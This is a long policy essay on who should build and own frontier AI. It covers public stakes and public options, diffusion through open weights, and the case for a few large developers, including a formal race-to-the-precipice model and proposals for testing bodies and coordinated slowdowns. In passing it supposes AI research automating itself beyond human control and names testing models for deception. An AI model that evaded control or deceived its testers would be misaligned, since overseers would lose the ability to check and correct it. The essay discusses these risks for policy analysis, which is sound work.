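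Smaller stakes have more support. President Trump has also proposed that the government take shares in AI companies, Fortune (2026) reports. His commerce secretary favours a sovereign wealth fund, while his treasury secretary would put the shares into "Trump Accounts", savings accounts for children. Altman has suggested that each leading AI company give the government 5 percent of its equity, according to Moon (2026), though it is unclear whether his competitors would agree (trend.at, 2026). Even if the 5 percent stake covered every company in Sanders's estimate and paid out at the same rate, each American would get only about $100 a year.

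Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders have also raised the possibility of nationalising AI laboratories that fail. A government could buy a bankrupt company cheaply, then publish its model weights or turn its models into a public option. Unlike the share transfer, nationalisation could therefore spread AI capability. But OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, so a government that took over either of them would inherit enormous bills. It would also have to persuade the researchers to stay.

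### Whether a government can run a good AI service

A government that trains a model can influence its answers about elections, history and the government itself. Officials could slant those answers without open censorship, through their choice of training data or through post-training. Schneier would guard against this with transparency and political oversight, and he points out that companies now make the same choices with little of either. His reply is reasonable for a country with strong institutions, but oversight works worst against a government determined to escape it.

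Competition is probably a better safeguard. People can switch from a biased public model if private and foreign ones are available. Outsiders can also look for bias more easily if the government publishes the model's weights and training data. This would not protect people who cannot choose which model is used, such as someone claiming benefits from an agency that relies on the public one.

Governments also buy technology slowly. Tan and colleagues acknowledge in their Airbus proposal that the Pentagon's long procurement process has delayed its use of new technology. Sitaraman and Pascal would avoid some of this delay by employing engineers directly, and they expect staff who believe in the mission to cost less than contractors. That expectation is optimistic for leading AI researchers, given how much more companies pay them than universities do.

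Hosting and adapting models takes skills that are less scarce, so a government could more easily hire people for that work. It would not need to own every layer of the supply chain. American national laboratories, for example, run some of the world's largest supercomputers, which they buy from companies and often help to design.

Even a technically good public model might attract few users. In July 2025, according to Tan and colleagues (2026), ChatGPT had about 80 percent of the world's consumer chatbot market, while Mistral's chatbot had less than 4 percent in France, its home country. Tan and colleagues answer doubts about public competence with the examples of GPS, the internet and the Hubble telescope, but those projects had no commercial rivals already ahead of them and spending far more.

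Tan and colleagues reply more convincingly that governments already spend money on AI and could spend it in ways that serve the public better. A public service could start with the agencies, schools and hospitals that need AI anyway. It could run open-weight models a few months behind the frontier and train its own only where companies will not, such as for languages with few speakers. Weak competitiveness would then matter much less, but the service would depend on companies, most of them Chinese, to keep releasing good models.

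Public money can also do damage by keeping a weak project alive or driving out private firms. The Airbus proposal cites Gaia-X, a European cloud project, and the battery maker Northvolt as cases in which politics interfered with commercial judgment. Tan and colleagues would therefore avoid permanent national quotas, set clear milestones and plan in advance for closing the company if it fails. They also warn that governments may lose interest too soon, as happened with the Galileo satellite system. A closure plan makes it harder to promise the long-term support that such a venture needs, and governments with jobs at stake may ignore the plan anyway.

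### When the regulator is also a shareholder

A government that owns half of an AI company has a reason to protect it. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, an opinion piece in the conservative *Washington Examiner*, warns that the government would have an incentive never to let the companies fail. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, notes that even a stake that small could create conflicts for regulators.

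The most detailed criticism is *An End to AI Competition?*, from the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank. It argues that companies could use the government's board members to lobby for rules that keep out new competitors, or to gain an advantage in winning public contracts. Suppliers might then put more effort into pleasing the White House than into making a good product. The think tank also objects that the government would have representatives on the boards of rival firms. US competition law generally bars one person from serving as a director of two competitors, because that person could help them coordinate.

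The bill addresses several of these points. Commissioners could not own shares in AI companies, could not have worked for one in the previous two years, and could not join one for five years afterwards. The commission would publish its votes every quarter. It could not use its shares to coordinate competitors, and the fund could not rescue a failing company. American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce the ban on coordination when all the government's representatives have the same goals. The ban on rescues covers only the fund's own money, so Congress could still pay for a bailout from elsewhere.

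The yearly payments would create a subtler conflict. If every household's cheque depended on the value of AI companies, a safety rule that lowered that value would also shrink the cheques, and voters might oppose it. Supporters can fairly reply that governments already tax company profits and still regulate companies. But half the equity is a much larger interest than a tax on profits, and each voter would receive the money directly. Non-voting shares would keep the government off company boards, but they would leave this conflict in place and remove the democratic control that Sanders wants.

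A public option creates a milder form of the problem if one agency both runs the service and regulates its competitors. A government can deal with that by giving the two jobs to separate agencies. Separating them would help much less with a public shareholding, because the payments would go to the whole electorate.

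## The case for many developers building on shared models

Some supporters of wide access care less about who owns the best models than about how many people use good ones. They think a country gains most when its hospitals, factories and tax offices all use AI, even if another country invented it. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes a historical case for this idea in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024).

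### Ding's theory of national power

According to the older leading-sector theory, a country becomes the dominant economic power by nearly monopolising innovation in a few new industries, such as cotton textiles or chemicals. Ding argues that the country that gains the most productivity, and with it the most power, is the one that most quickly spreads general-purpose technologies through its whole economy. These technologies, such as electricity, keep improving, have uses in most industries and make other technologies more useful. *From Laboratory to Hegemony* (2024), a review of the book by the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, explains that leading-sector theorists expect the largest effects soon after an invention, while Ding expects them decades later.

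Ding attributes differences in how fast countries adopt new technologies mainly to "skill infrastructure", the education and training that produce ordinary engineers rather than star scientists. A country with more engineers has more people who can adapt a new technology to a particular factory. Training also turns know-how into standard methods, so that a technique from one plant works in the next. Through links between universities and firms, new findings reach the people who can use them, and teachers learn which skills employers lack. Mechanics' institutes provided this training through evening lectures during the first industrial revolution, whereas the spread of computers relied on university degrees in computer science.

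Ding tests the theory on three industrial revolutions. In Britain's, from about 1780 to 1840, productivity did not begin to rise steeply until decades after the invention of the spinning jenny and the water frame. Ding attributes this growth to the spread of machinery across many industries, which depended on a large class of mechanical and civil engineers. Between 1870 and 1914, Germany had the most celebrated chemists, but the United States became the leading economy. American manufacturers had adopted machine tools and interchangeable parts, and used basic chemical processes in many industries.

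Ding's counterexample is Japan, which led in semiconductors and consumer electronics in the 1980s. Many people expected it to overtake the United States, but it never did. Ding argues that this was because American firms used computers more widely, with the help of far more software engineers. He also examines software-engineering education and computer use across a larger group of countries.

Ding expects the contest between the United States and China to depend on their success in "diffusing AI throughout their economies over many decades". In the book he judged the United States better placed because it had more people able to apply AI. He thinks the U.S. government worries too much about advanced technology leaking to China, and that turning away Chinese students would shrink America's supply of AI engineers. *Two Loops* (2026), a more recent working paper from the U.S.-China Economic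 and Security Review Commission, is less reassuring for Americans. It describes how open models let Chinese factories, logistics networks and robotics firms use AI cheaply. If Ding is right about diffusion, this use of AI matters more than the few months' lead the best American models have over Chinese ones.

### How well the history supports Ding

The journal *Asia Policy* invited other scholars to review Ding's book and printed his reply. The reviews in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) were mostly admiring. Daniel Drezner of Tufts University, who had previously written that great powers rose through a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors, agreed that scholars had paid those sectors too much attention. But he objected that nobody can tell in advance which technologies will prove to be general-purpose, so the theory explains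 the past better than it guides policy. Ding replied that researchers can get early clues from patents by counting how many different fields mention a technology. Drezner's objection is now much weaker for AI, because people already use the same models for translation, programming and hospital records.

A harder problem is that the argument can become circular. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, of the University of California, Irvine, wanted Ding to specify beforehand which training institutions work. Otherwise anyone can declare a country's institutions effective just because a technology spread there. Ding conceded that he does not identify the precise arrangements. A government that accepts his theory must still guess whether to spend on doctorates, short courses or technical colleges. It may also find little political support for any of them, because the benefits are spread across the economy,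 whereas a favoured industry can lobby for itself.

The Japanese case is weaker than it first appears because, as David Kang of the University of Southern California points out, Japan had far fewer people than the United States. Ding puts the ratio at about half, so Japan would have needed twice America's output per person to match its total output, which was unlikely however widely its firms used computers. Ding answers that he is interested in a combination of size and efficiency, and that Japan reached 71 percent of American GDP and about 85 percent of American GDP per person. Those two figures cannot be on the same basis, since half as many people at 85 percent of the income would produce about 43 percent of the output. Presumably only one is adjusted for differences in prices. Slow diffusion may well have held back Japanese productivity, but it probably did not decide which economy was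 larger.

In written testimony to the US Senate, Ding (2023) also acknowledged that countries good at inventing are often good at spreading inventions too, partly because the inventing country gets a head start on adopting them. Because the two abilities so often occur together, it is hard to separate them using a handful of historical cases.

Even if Ding is right, a country may not need open-weight models, because firms with good engineers could spread AI through closed services bought from OpenAI or Google. Open weights help most where price, privacy or the need to modify a model makes closed services impractical, as privacy did at the Brussels hospital.

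### Why adoption may be slow

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, draw on Ding in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They mean that people can keep control of AI and that it will change the economy over decades. (Kapoor is also a senior fellow at Mozilla, which favours open models.)

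Their essay separates four stages that others often treat as one. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people and firms adopt the products, and organisations, laws and habits change to suit them. Different things limit the speed of each stage, so faster invention need not speed up the rest. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, written later in 2025, they criticised readers who had come to agree with them because GPT-5 was disappointing. Their argument allows for models to keep improving, so impressive new models do not refute it.

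Safety concerns are one of the limits on how fast AI can be adopted. The health-software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in the company's own tests, but it missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so its predictions relied partly on what doctors had already concluded. Hospitals have good reason to move slowly when mistakes like this are discovered only after a tool is in use.

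Organisations can be slow to adopt technology even when nobody's life is at risk. Factory owners saw little benefit from electric motors for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. The gains came when they redesigned whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to need similar experiments with AI, often repeated firm by firm, because much of what an organisation knows is not written down. They also warn against measuring adoption by the number of users. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all work hours. That estimate is more than two years old and is a poor guide to current use.

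The comparison with electricity could fail if AI does some of the adapting itself. An electric motor could not redesign a factory, but an AI model can write the software that connects it to a company's records. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI might be a special case for this kind of reason. *Lab vs. Life* contrasts the normal-technology view with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence emerges in relative isolation inside a laboratory. If most progress can happen there, the laboratory's owner might gain a decisive lead long before anyone else had reorganised their work around AI. Wide use would then matter much less than Ding or the Princeton authors suppose.

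### Resilience instead of restricted access

Narayanan and Kapoor use the word "nonproliferation" for policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences for developers or a ban on open weights. They prefer resilience, meaning a society's ability to limit damage when something goes wrong and to recover from it.

Supporters of wide access argue that a model often cannot detect whether a request is harmful. A fraudster's request for a persuasive email can look just like a marketer's. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work against the fraudster no matter which model, if any, wrote the message. Restrictions on models are also hard to enforce, because the knowledge needed to build them is widespread and training them is getting cheaper. And if everyone depends on a few permitted models, one flaw can affect all of them at once, much as worms spread through Microsoft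 Windows in the 2000s.

The journalist Derek Thompson accepted their account of slow economic change but thought the risks might justify extraordinary government action. Their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, agrees that slow adoption offers no protection against criminals, who do not have to reorganise a company before they can do harm. It argues that the danger depends on whether a new ability helps attackers more than defenders. Restricting access might help briefly, but they estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. They would spend money on finding flaws in the software of schools, hospitals and power grids, and on screening orders for synthetic biological material.

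The estimate of "a few months" may be too low. The lag is eight to ten months on private tests, and defenders could do a good deal in that time. A larger problem is that governments may not do the work. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves describe the American record on resilience as underwhelming, since resilience takes legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies. Hospitals, for example, could easily still be badly defended when models become widely available.

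They also admit that some of their advice would backfire if AI became superintelligent, because open releases and competition would make it harder to control. They recommend going ahead cautiously and staying ready to change course, though a government that did so could stop only future releases.

### The open-weights letter

Companies have also made several of these arguments. Twenty-five companies and organisations signed Nvidia's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) on July 24, while the Trump administration was debating how to respond to Chinese open-weight models. Like Ding, the signatories think American leadership shouldn't be measured by one frontier model. They want AI in "factories, hospitals, farms, classrooms, and main street businesses".

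The signatories' argument about access is mainly about cost. A start-up or university can build on an open model without training its own, and can save expensive frontier models for the few tasks that need them. The signatories also expect open weights to create competition among model developers, cloud providers, chip makers and application companies. Customers would keep control of their data and could modify a model, move it to another provider and keep any improvements they made.

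On security, the signatories concede that developers lose control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that closed models can also be stolen or misused, and that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Outsiders can also inspect an open model for flaws. The letter's only evidence for how much this helps defenders in practice is the comparison with open-source software.

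The letter makes several requests of policymakers:

- They should expand access to compute for start-ups and researchers.
- They should invest in shared training assets, meaning datasets, tools and methods of evaluation.
- They should avoid "premature restrictions on open models".
- They should not restrict distillation in general. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, and the signatories would use narrower legal and commercial measures against unlawful copying of closed models.

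The first two requests resemble Konwinski's research commons, and both companies he co-founded, Perplexity and Databricks, have signed the letter. But the letter doesn't specify a budget or an agency to spend it. It also leaves out education, the main requirement in Ding's theory. Cheap weights and extra chips may do little for a firm without people who can use them.

### Who signed, and what they sell

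Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a copy of the letter with a longer list of names, listed more than 270 signatories by August 3. The table gives examples.

| Main business | Among the first 25 | Joined by August 3 | What they could gain from open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and computers | Nvidia, Dell | AMD, Intel, Lenovo | More customers who need machines to run models |
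| Cloud computing | Microsoft | Amazon, Google, CoreWeave | More customers who rent machines |
| AI models | Meta, Mistral, Reflection | OpenAI, Cohere | Wider use of any models they release openly |
| Business and security software | ServiceNow, Palantir, CrowdStrike | Databricks, SAP, Zoom | A cheaper ingredient for their products |
| Investment | Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator | General Catalyst, ARK Invest | Lower costs for start-ups they own shares in |

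Non-profits such as Mozilla and the Linux Foundation also signed, but Anthropic, which sells closed models, did not. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that capable open-weight models are harder to control because developers cannot revoke or update them.

A company's business model helps predict its position on open models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. Nvidia gains from every model that adds to demand for its chips. Anthropic and OpenAI earn their money from models that only they can offer, and cheap open alternatives could reduce their profits. Yet OpenAI and Google, which both offer mostly closed models, signed the letter supporting open-weight AI within days. They gave up little by signing, because the letter does not commit anyone to release anything.

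### Whether open weights entrench the sellers of chips and cloud services

Many of the signatories sell computing, which raises the suspicion that open weights would mostly enrich them. In a hypothetical example, a firm pays a closed developer $10 for 100 tasks, of which $4 covers chips and hosting and $6 goes to the developer. A cloud company then offers an equally good open model at half the price, and the firm runs three times as many tasks. The firm now spends $15, all of which goes to the cloud company and its suppliers, while the open model's developer gets nothing. The Brussels hospital's spending on its server followed the same pattern.

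In *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, an opinion piece for the left-wing news site Truthout, Scott (2026) fears that AI will become embedded throughout society while a few companies still own the most powerful systems and the infrastructure. Georgetown Law's *Diffuse and Democratize* makes a related argument that, among countries, bottlenecks give the advantage to whoever controls the channels through which others reach AI. The list of signatories gives some support to Scott's worry, since four of the five companies that own most of the world's AI compute (Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft) have signed.

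This counts heavily against the letter's promise to keep the gains from being "concentrated in a few hands". It is a weaker reason to oppose open weights, because closed models need chips and data centres too. If governments banned open releases, the same companies would still own most of the compute, and customers would have fewer models to choose from.

Supporters can also reply that ownership of chips is only one kind of power. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China’s open source AI* explains that a closed model sends data back to the company that serves it, whereas users can run an open model on their own computers and adapt it. *Alternatives to Concentrated AI* (2026), from the Decentralization Research Center, draws on 36 interviews and nearly thirty working systems, institutions and standards. It finds that chip manufacturing and frontier-scale training remain concentrated but that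 working alternatives exist everywhere else. The centre promotes decentralised technology, and some builders wrote the case studies of their own projects, so this is better evidence that alternatives are possible than that many people use them.

How much control users gain depends on where they run the model. Alibaba cannot switch off or change the model on the Brussels hospital's own server. A small firm that rents the same model from a cloud company still sends its data to someone else's machines. The firm can move the model to a competing host if the price rises, which a customer of a closed model cannot do, but the new host may well rent its chips from one of the same five companies.

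## The case for a few large companies

Few people argue outright that only a handful of companies should build frontier models. The case for it combines two arguments, usually made by different people. The economic argument is that a few big firms can develop the best models more cheaply than many small ones, and then sell them to everyone. The safety argument is that governments can supervise a few developers more easily than many, and that a few can more easily agree to slow down.

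### Fixed costs

A developer pays for research and training once, however many people use the model. If that costs $1 billion, a billion users could cover it with a dollar each, while ten million users would have to pay $100 each. Economists call this fall in cost per user an economy of scale. If ten companies each spend $1 billion on much the same model, they duplicate $9 billion of work. In extreme cases, such as water pipes, economies of scale make a second supplier wasteful.

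The final training run is probably a smaller part of this cost than many people suppose. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. (Jared Kaplan is a co-founder and the chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes Claude.) On chips like those in the Brussels hospital's server, running at 40 percent of their peak speed, 10²⁶ operations would take about 70 million chip-hours. Renting the chips at the $1.50 an hour implied by the Airbus proposal's budget would cost roughly $100 million, which many governments could afford.

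The larger fixed cost is the research that comes first. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, but still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because researchers need it to find out which ideas work. A company with a billion users can spread the cost of failed experiments across all of them. The cost of serving those users, however, grows with use, because every extra question takes more chip time. The argument from fixed costs therefore applies mainly to the half or so of OpenAI's computing power that goes to research and training.

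A large firm may also gain by doing several jobs itself. Google designs chips, runs data centres, trains models and puts them into products that people already use. Its chip designers can plan for the arithmetic its future models will need, and it avoids paying another company's profit margin on those chips. Its researchers can see where users run into trouble, which helps them improve the next model and attract more users. But OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips and still compete with Google at the frontier, so a company seems able to do without this advantage if it can sign large enough contracts.

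Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). An S-1 is the document a company files before selling shares to the American public. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, puts the company's commitments at $441 billion. Either sum would pay for thousands of $100 million training runs, so most of the money must be for research, service and growth.

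### Private capital and rented access

Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it, by Mowshowitz's reading of the filing. In September 2026 OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion more at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). That round would be at least twenty times the $1.5 billion that the US government was spending on non-defence academic AI research. Legislatures rarely approve such sums within months, and if a private investment fails, investors rather than taxpayers bear the first losses.

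*Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) also reports a net loss of $80.7 billion. Mowshowitz explains that this loss came from revaluing notes (a form of debt) as the company's shares rose, and that Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year, so the loss may not mean that the bet is failing. Investors put up the money for this bet in the hope of large profits, which is why some defenders of closed models argue that free models deter investment.

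People can also use AI without being able to build it, just as they use electricity without owning a power station. Any of OpenAI's billion or so users, including a student with an ordinary account, can use a model that no university has the means to develop. Competition among the leading companies should push them to pass on some of their gains through lower prices or better models. These companies do compete. Even Karpf (2026), a critic of the industry, describes Anthropic in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* as beating OpenAI at its own game.

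This is a good argument about access, but it is much less relevant to who learns to train models or who owns the profits. It also depends on the companies competing hard with one another, which conflicts with the part of the safety argument that depends on their agreeing not to.

### Fewer places to test models and withdraw access

A government can ask the developer of a closed model to let officials test it before release, and later to monitor its users or withdraw it. Clark, in *Import AI 465*, writes that most ideas about AI policy and safety assume this kind of control over a small number of companies. (Jack Clark is another co-founder of Anthropic, which benefits if policymakers prefer closed models.)

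The US government used that control twice in the summer of 2026. Fears about cyberattacks led officials to intervene first over Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then over OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026). The government had Anthropic's models suspended and GPT-5.6 delayed, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). Officials could not have suspended or delayed models whose weights thousands of people had already copied.

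Control over the leading companies may delay wide access to similar capabilities by only a few months, though, and the delay helps only if defenders use it to fix known flaws. Clark cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which recent open-weight models matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. He also describes Kimi K3, a Chinese model that came close to the best closed models on many tests and whose developer had promised to publish the weights.

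### A model of racing developers

The best-known formal argument for having fewer developers is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short report from Oxford University's now-closed Future of Humanity Institute. It describes several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI, where each team can go faster by taking fewer precautions.

Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

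A team values its own success at 1, any disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number µ determines how much skill matters. When µ is large, a skilled team can win without cutting corners, but when µ is close to 0, almost any team can win by being reckless.

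Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team would want to change on its own. Suppose first that nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. All the teams then choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, two things happen:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s × e to the team, so it gains εse/µ.
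- It might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. This costs it ε/n.

Teams keep cutting safety until a further cut would lose them as much as it gained, which happens at s = µ/(en). If µ is at least en, they take every precaution. When safety is below that maximum, doubling the number of teams halves it. With more rivals, a team is less likely to have won without the extra risk, so it has less to lose by taking it.

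If each team knows its own capability, x, but not the others', the equilibrium becomes s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. The most capable team always wins, and weaker teams take more risks in the hope of catching up.

If every team knows the others' capabilities, only the gap Δ between the two most capable teams matters. The leader chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ is larger than e. At that level, the second team could win only by taking more risk than winning is worth. A leader with a close rival therefore takes few precautions.

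The table gives the chance of disaster that these formulas produce when µ is 2 and e is 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In every row, disaster is more likely with more teams and least likely when teams know no one's capabilities, including their own. But these results depend on the settings. When both µ and e are low, teams can be safer if they know one another's capabilities than if each knows only its own. When each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, adding teams can reduce the danger. At µ = 10 and e = 1, going from two teams to five lowers the risk of disaster from 1.3 percent to 0.5 percent, because only weak teams take big risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

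### Which assumptions do the work

The percentages are illustrations, since nobody has measured µ or e for real AI companies. The general result depends heavily on the assumption that the race has one finishing line and that the first to cross it gains a decisive advantage. Today's companies release new models every few months, so a company that comes second can catch up and has less reason to gamble than a team in the model. The exception is a company whose managers expect a coming breakthrough to decide the race permanently, and several managers do talk as if such a breakthrough were likely.

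The model also assumes that precautions always slow a team down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks competition can partly reward them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says that after a few did so, those companies became much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top" and accepts that commercial pressure also drives a race to the bottom. His evidence is his own experience at a company that advertises its caution, so it shows that the effect can exist but not whether it is stronger than the race to the bottom.

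The model's key assumption for public funding is that every new team draws its capability from the same range as the others and so has the same chance of winning. This does not describe a hospital that adapts a downloaded AI system or a university laboratory with a small grant. When everyone knows who is ahead, an extra team affects the leader only if it comes close to the front. The model therefore gives a reason to oppose funding a serious new competitor, such as the proposed Airbus for AI, but little reason to oppose grants for testing, clean data or training engineers.

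Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge. Taken to its conclusion, the argument about races favors a single developer over a few, because a single developer would have nobody to race against. They also suggest that teams could reduce enmity by building trust and sharing discoveries, but this advice can conflict with their finding that knowing about rivals is often dangerous.

### Bostrom on openness

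In his 2017 paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, distinguished openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. He expected more openness to be mostly good in the short term, since more people could use what already existed.

He worried about the period just before very advanced AI arrives. If the leading developer shares its code and scientific results, its rivals catch up, and it has less time to spend on safety. A company that is six months ahead can stop for three months of testing and keep its lead, but if openness has cut that lead to one month, the same pause puts a rival in front. In the racing model, openness shrinks the gap Δ, which makes the leader less careful.

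Bostrom thought that openness about safety techniques and a developer's goals was probably good in both the short and the long term, and that openness could make it harder for a small group to monopolise advanced AI. His paper supports publishing safety research freely while being more careful with methods and weights that help competitors catch up. A publicly funded research commons could follow that rule, but its managers would often struggle to tell the two kinds of work apart, because a technique that makes a model more reliable usually makes it more useful too.

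### Hassabis's standards body

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that the United States set up an organisation to test frontier models. It would be based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Hassabis wants AI companies to provide most of its funding, so that it can afford expert staff and large amounts of compute. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

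The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as frontier. At first, companies would voluntarily submit these models up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous skills in areas such as cyberattacks and biology, and for signs of deception. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could offer it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough.

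All this is much easier with a few developers. Experts can spend weeks on each of a dozen models, but not on each of several thousand. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, such as those from start-ups and universities, so most work funded by public grants could continue as before. The thresholds would rise as models improved.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella were among those who praised the idea, according to Peers in *Hassabis’ AI Standards Idea Gets Support*. Axios found that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis agreed on the outline of a system with outside testing and a body that could limit access to dangerous models. The government would still have to give that body its powers. According to Fortune (2026), the Securities and Exchange Commission is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to a self-regulatory organisation, which may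 explain reports that it would oversee this one.

### Pacing the Frontier

Two weeks after Hassabis published his plan, more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed an open letter about slowing AI development. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warns that companies may soon automate AI research and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. It calls on the US government to back international work on the technology and rules that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but does not call for an immediate slowdown.

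The signatories included Amodei and Kaplan of Anthropic, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Meta AI chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. On the day of publication, 1,116 of the 1,134 signatories worked for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Meta. The total later reached 1,324, according to Willison (2026).

The letter says that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by racing whatever the others do, even though all would be better off if everyone held back. A small group is more likely to escape this problem because its members can watch one another. Five companies form 10 pairs that have to trust each other, while fifty form 1,225.

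A small group of companies can act quickly, as events in the autumn of 2026 showed. On September 12, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that outside evaluators work inside every frontier company, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek agreement with countries such as China. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI publicly agreed with the proposal the same day. By the end of the month six companies had signed a one-page safety accord at the White House.

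Pachocki later suggested making a slowdown measurable by having companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Companies would promise not to cross each limit until they had become better at understanding and monitoring AI. He published OpenAI's record of this measure, and Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's. In the racing model, rivals who see how close they are may take more risks, which is some reason for caution, but the model no longer applies if they keep to an agreement. A more practical weakness is that pretraining loss ignores gains from post-training, so a company could respect the limit and still build a much more capable model.

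An agreement among American companies would not bind Chinese developers. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues work for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that worries about human extinction from AI. In *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), they argue that the agreement would still slow Chinese developers by leaving them weaker American models to distill from and worse algorithms to steal. This would help only as far as Chinese progress depends on American models, and Chinese companies could use the time to catch up through their own research.

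### A handful of companies can still race

There were already only a few leading companies when they began to warn about the race between them. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that executives and researchers increasingly think they cannot safely slow it on their own. The racing model also predicts danger with few competitors. In its example, even two bitter rivals run a 42 percent risk of disaster when they know each other's strength. A small group of companies can reach an agreement more easily, but each company still has a reason to break it.

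Anthropic's plans show how strong that reason is. Mowshowitz interprets its filing to mean that it will accept outside evaluators even if other companies don't, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. He adds that the company's main business plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that it expects to lose to competitors if the plan fails. Amodei says that this process of AI improving AI could outrun human control. OpenAI said it would delay its stock-market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", but Basu reports that it was seeking its new $30 billion at the same time.

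An agreement to slow down may also be illegal. Huamani reports that six days after Amodei's essay appeared, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They accept that each company may slow down by itself, but argue that rivals who agree to improve their products more slowly give customers less for their money, which is the usual objection to a cartel. Amodei had foreseen this problem and asked the government to mediate such talks "or at least enable" them. The lawsuit is central to the case for large companies because that case relies on competition between them to spread the benefits.

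### Rules that protect their authors

Companies that help write safety rules can shape them to suit themselves. Dave Karpf, who studies political communication at George Washington University, believes Amodei means what he says but thinks all his proposals benefit Anthropic. In particular, Amodei wants the law to require testing and auditing that Anthropic already does, so the new costs would fall mainly on its competitors. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* charges more bluntly that his warnings conveniently crush his competition. Willison reports Anthropic's reply that it has never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

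Hassabis's plan raises a similar concern, even though it exempts small developers. A newcomer would have to submit to the tests just as it became good enough to threaten Google. Open-weight developers would face a harder problem, because the proposed body expects companies to fix serious flaws after release, and these developers cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded. A strict test could therefore keep the best open models off the American market even if no law mentioned them. Voting seats for open-source developers would help only if there were enough seats to influence the body's decisions.

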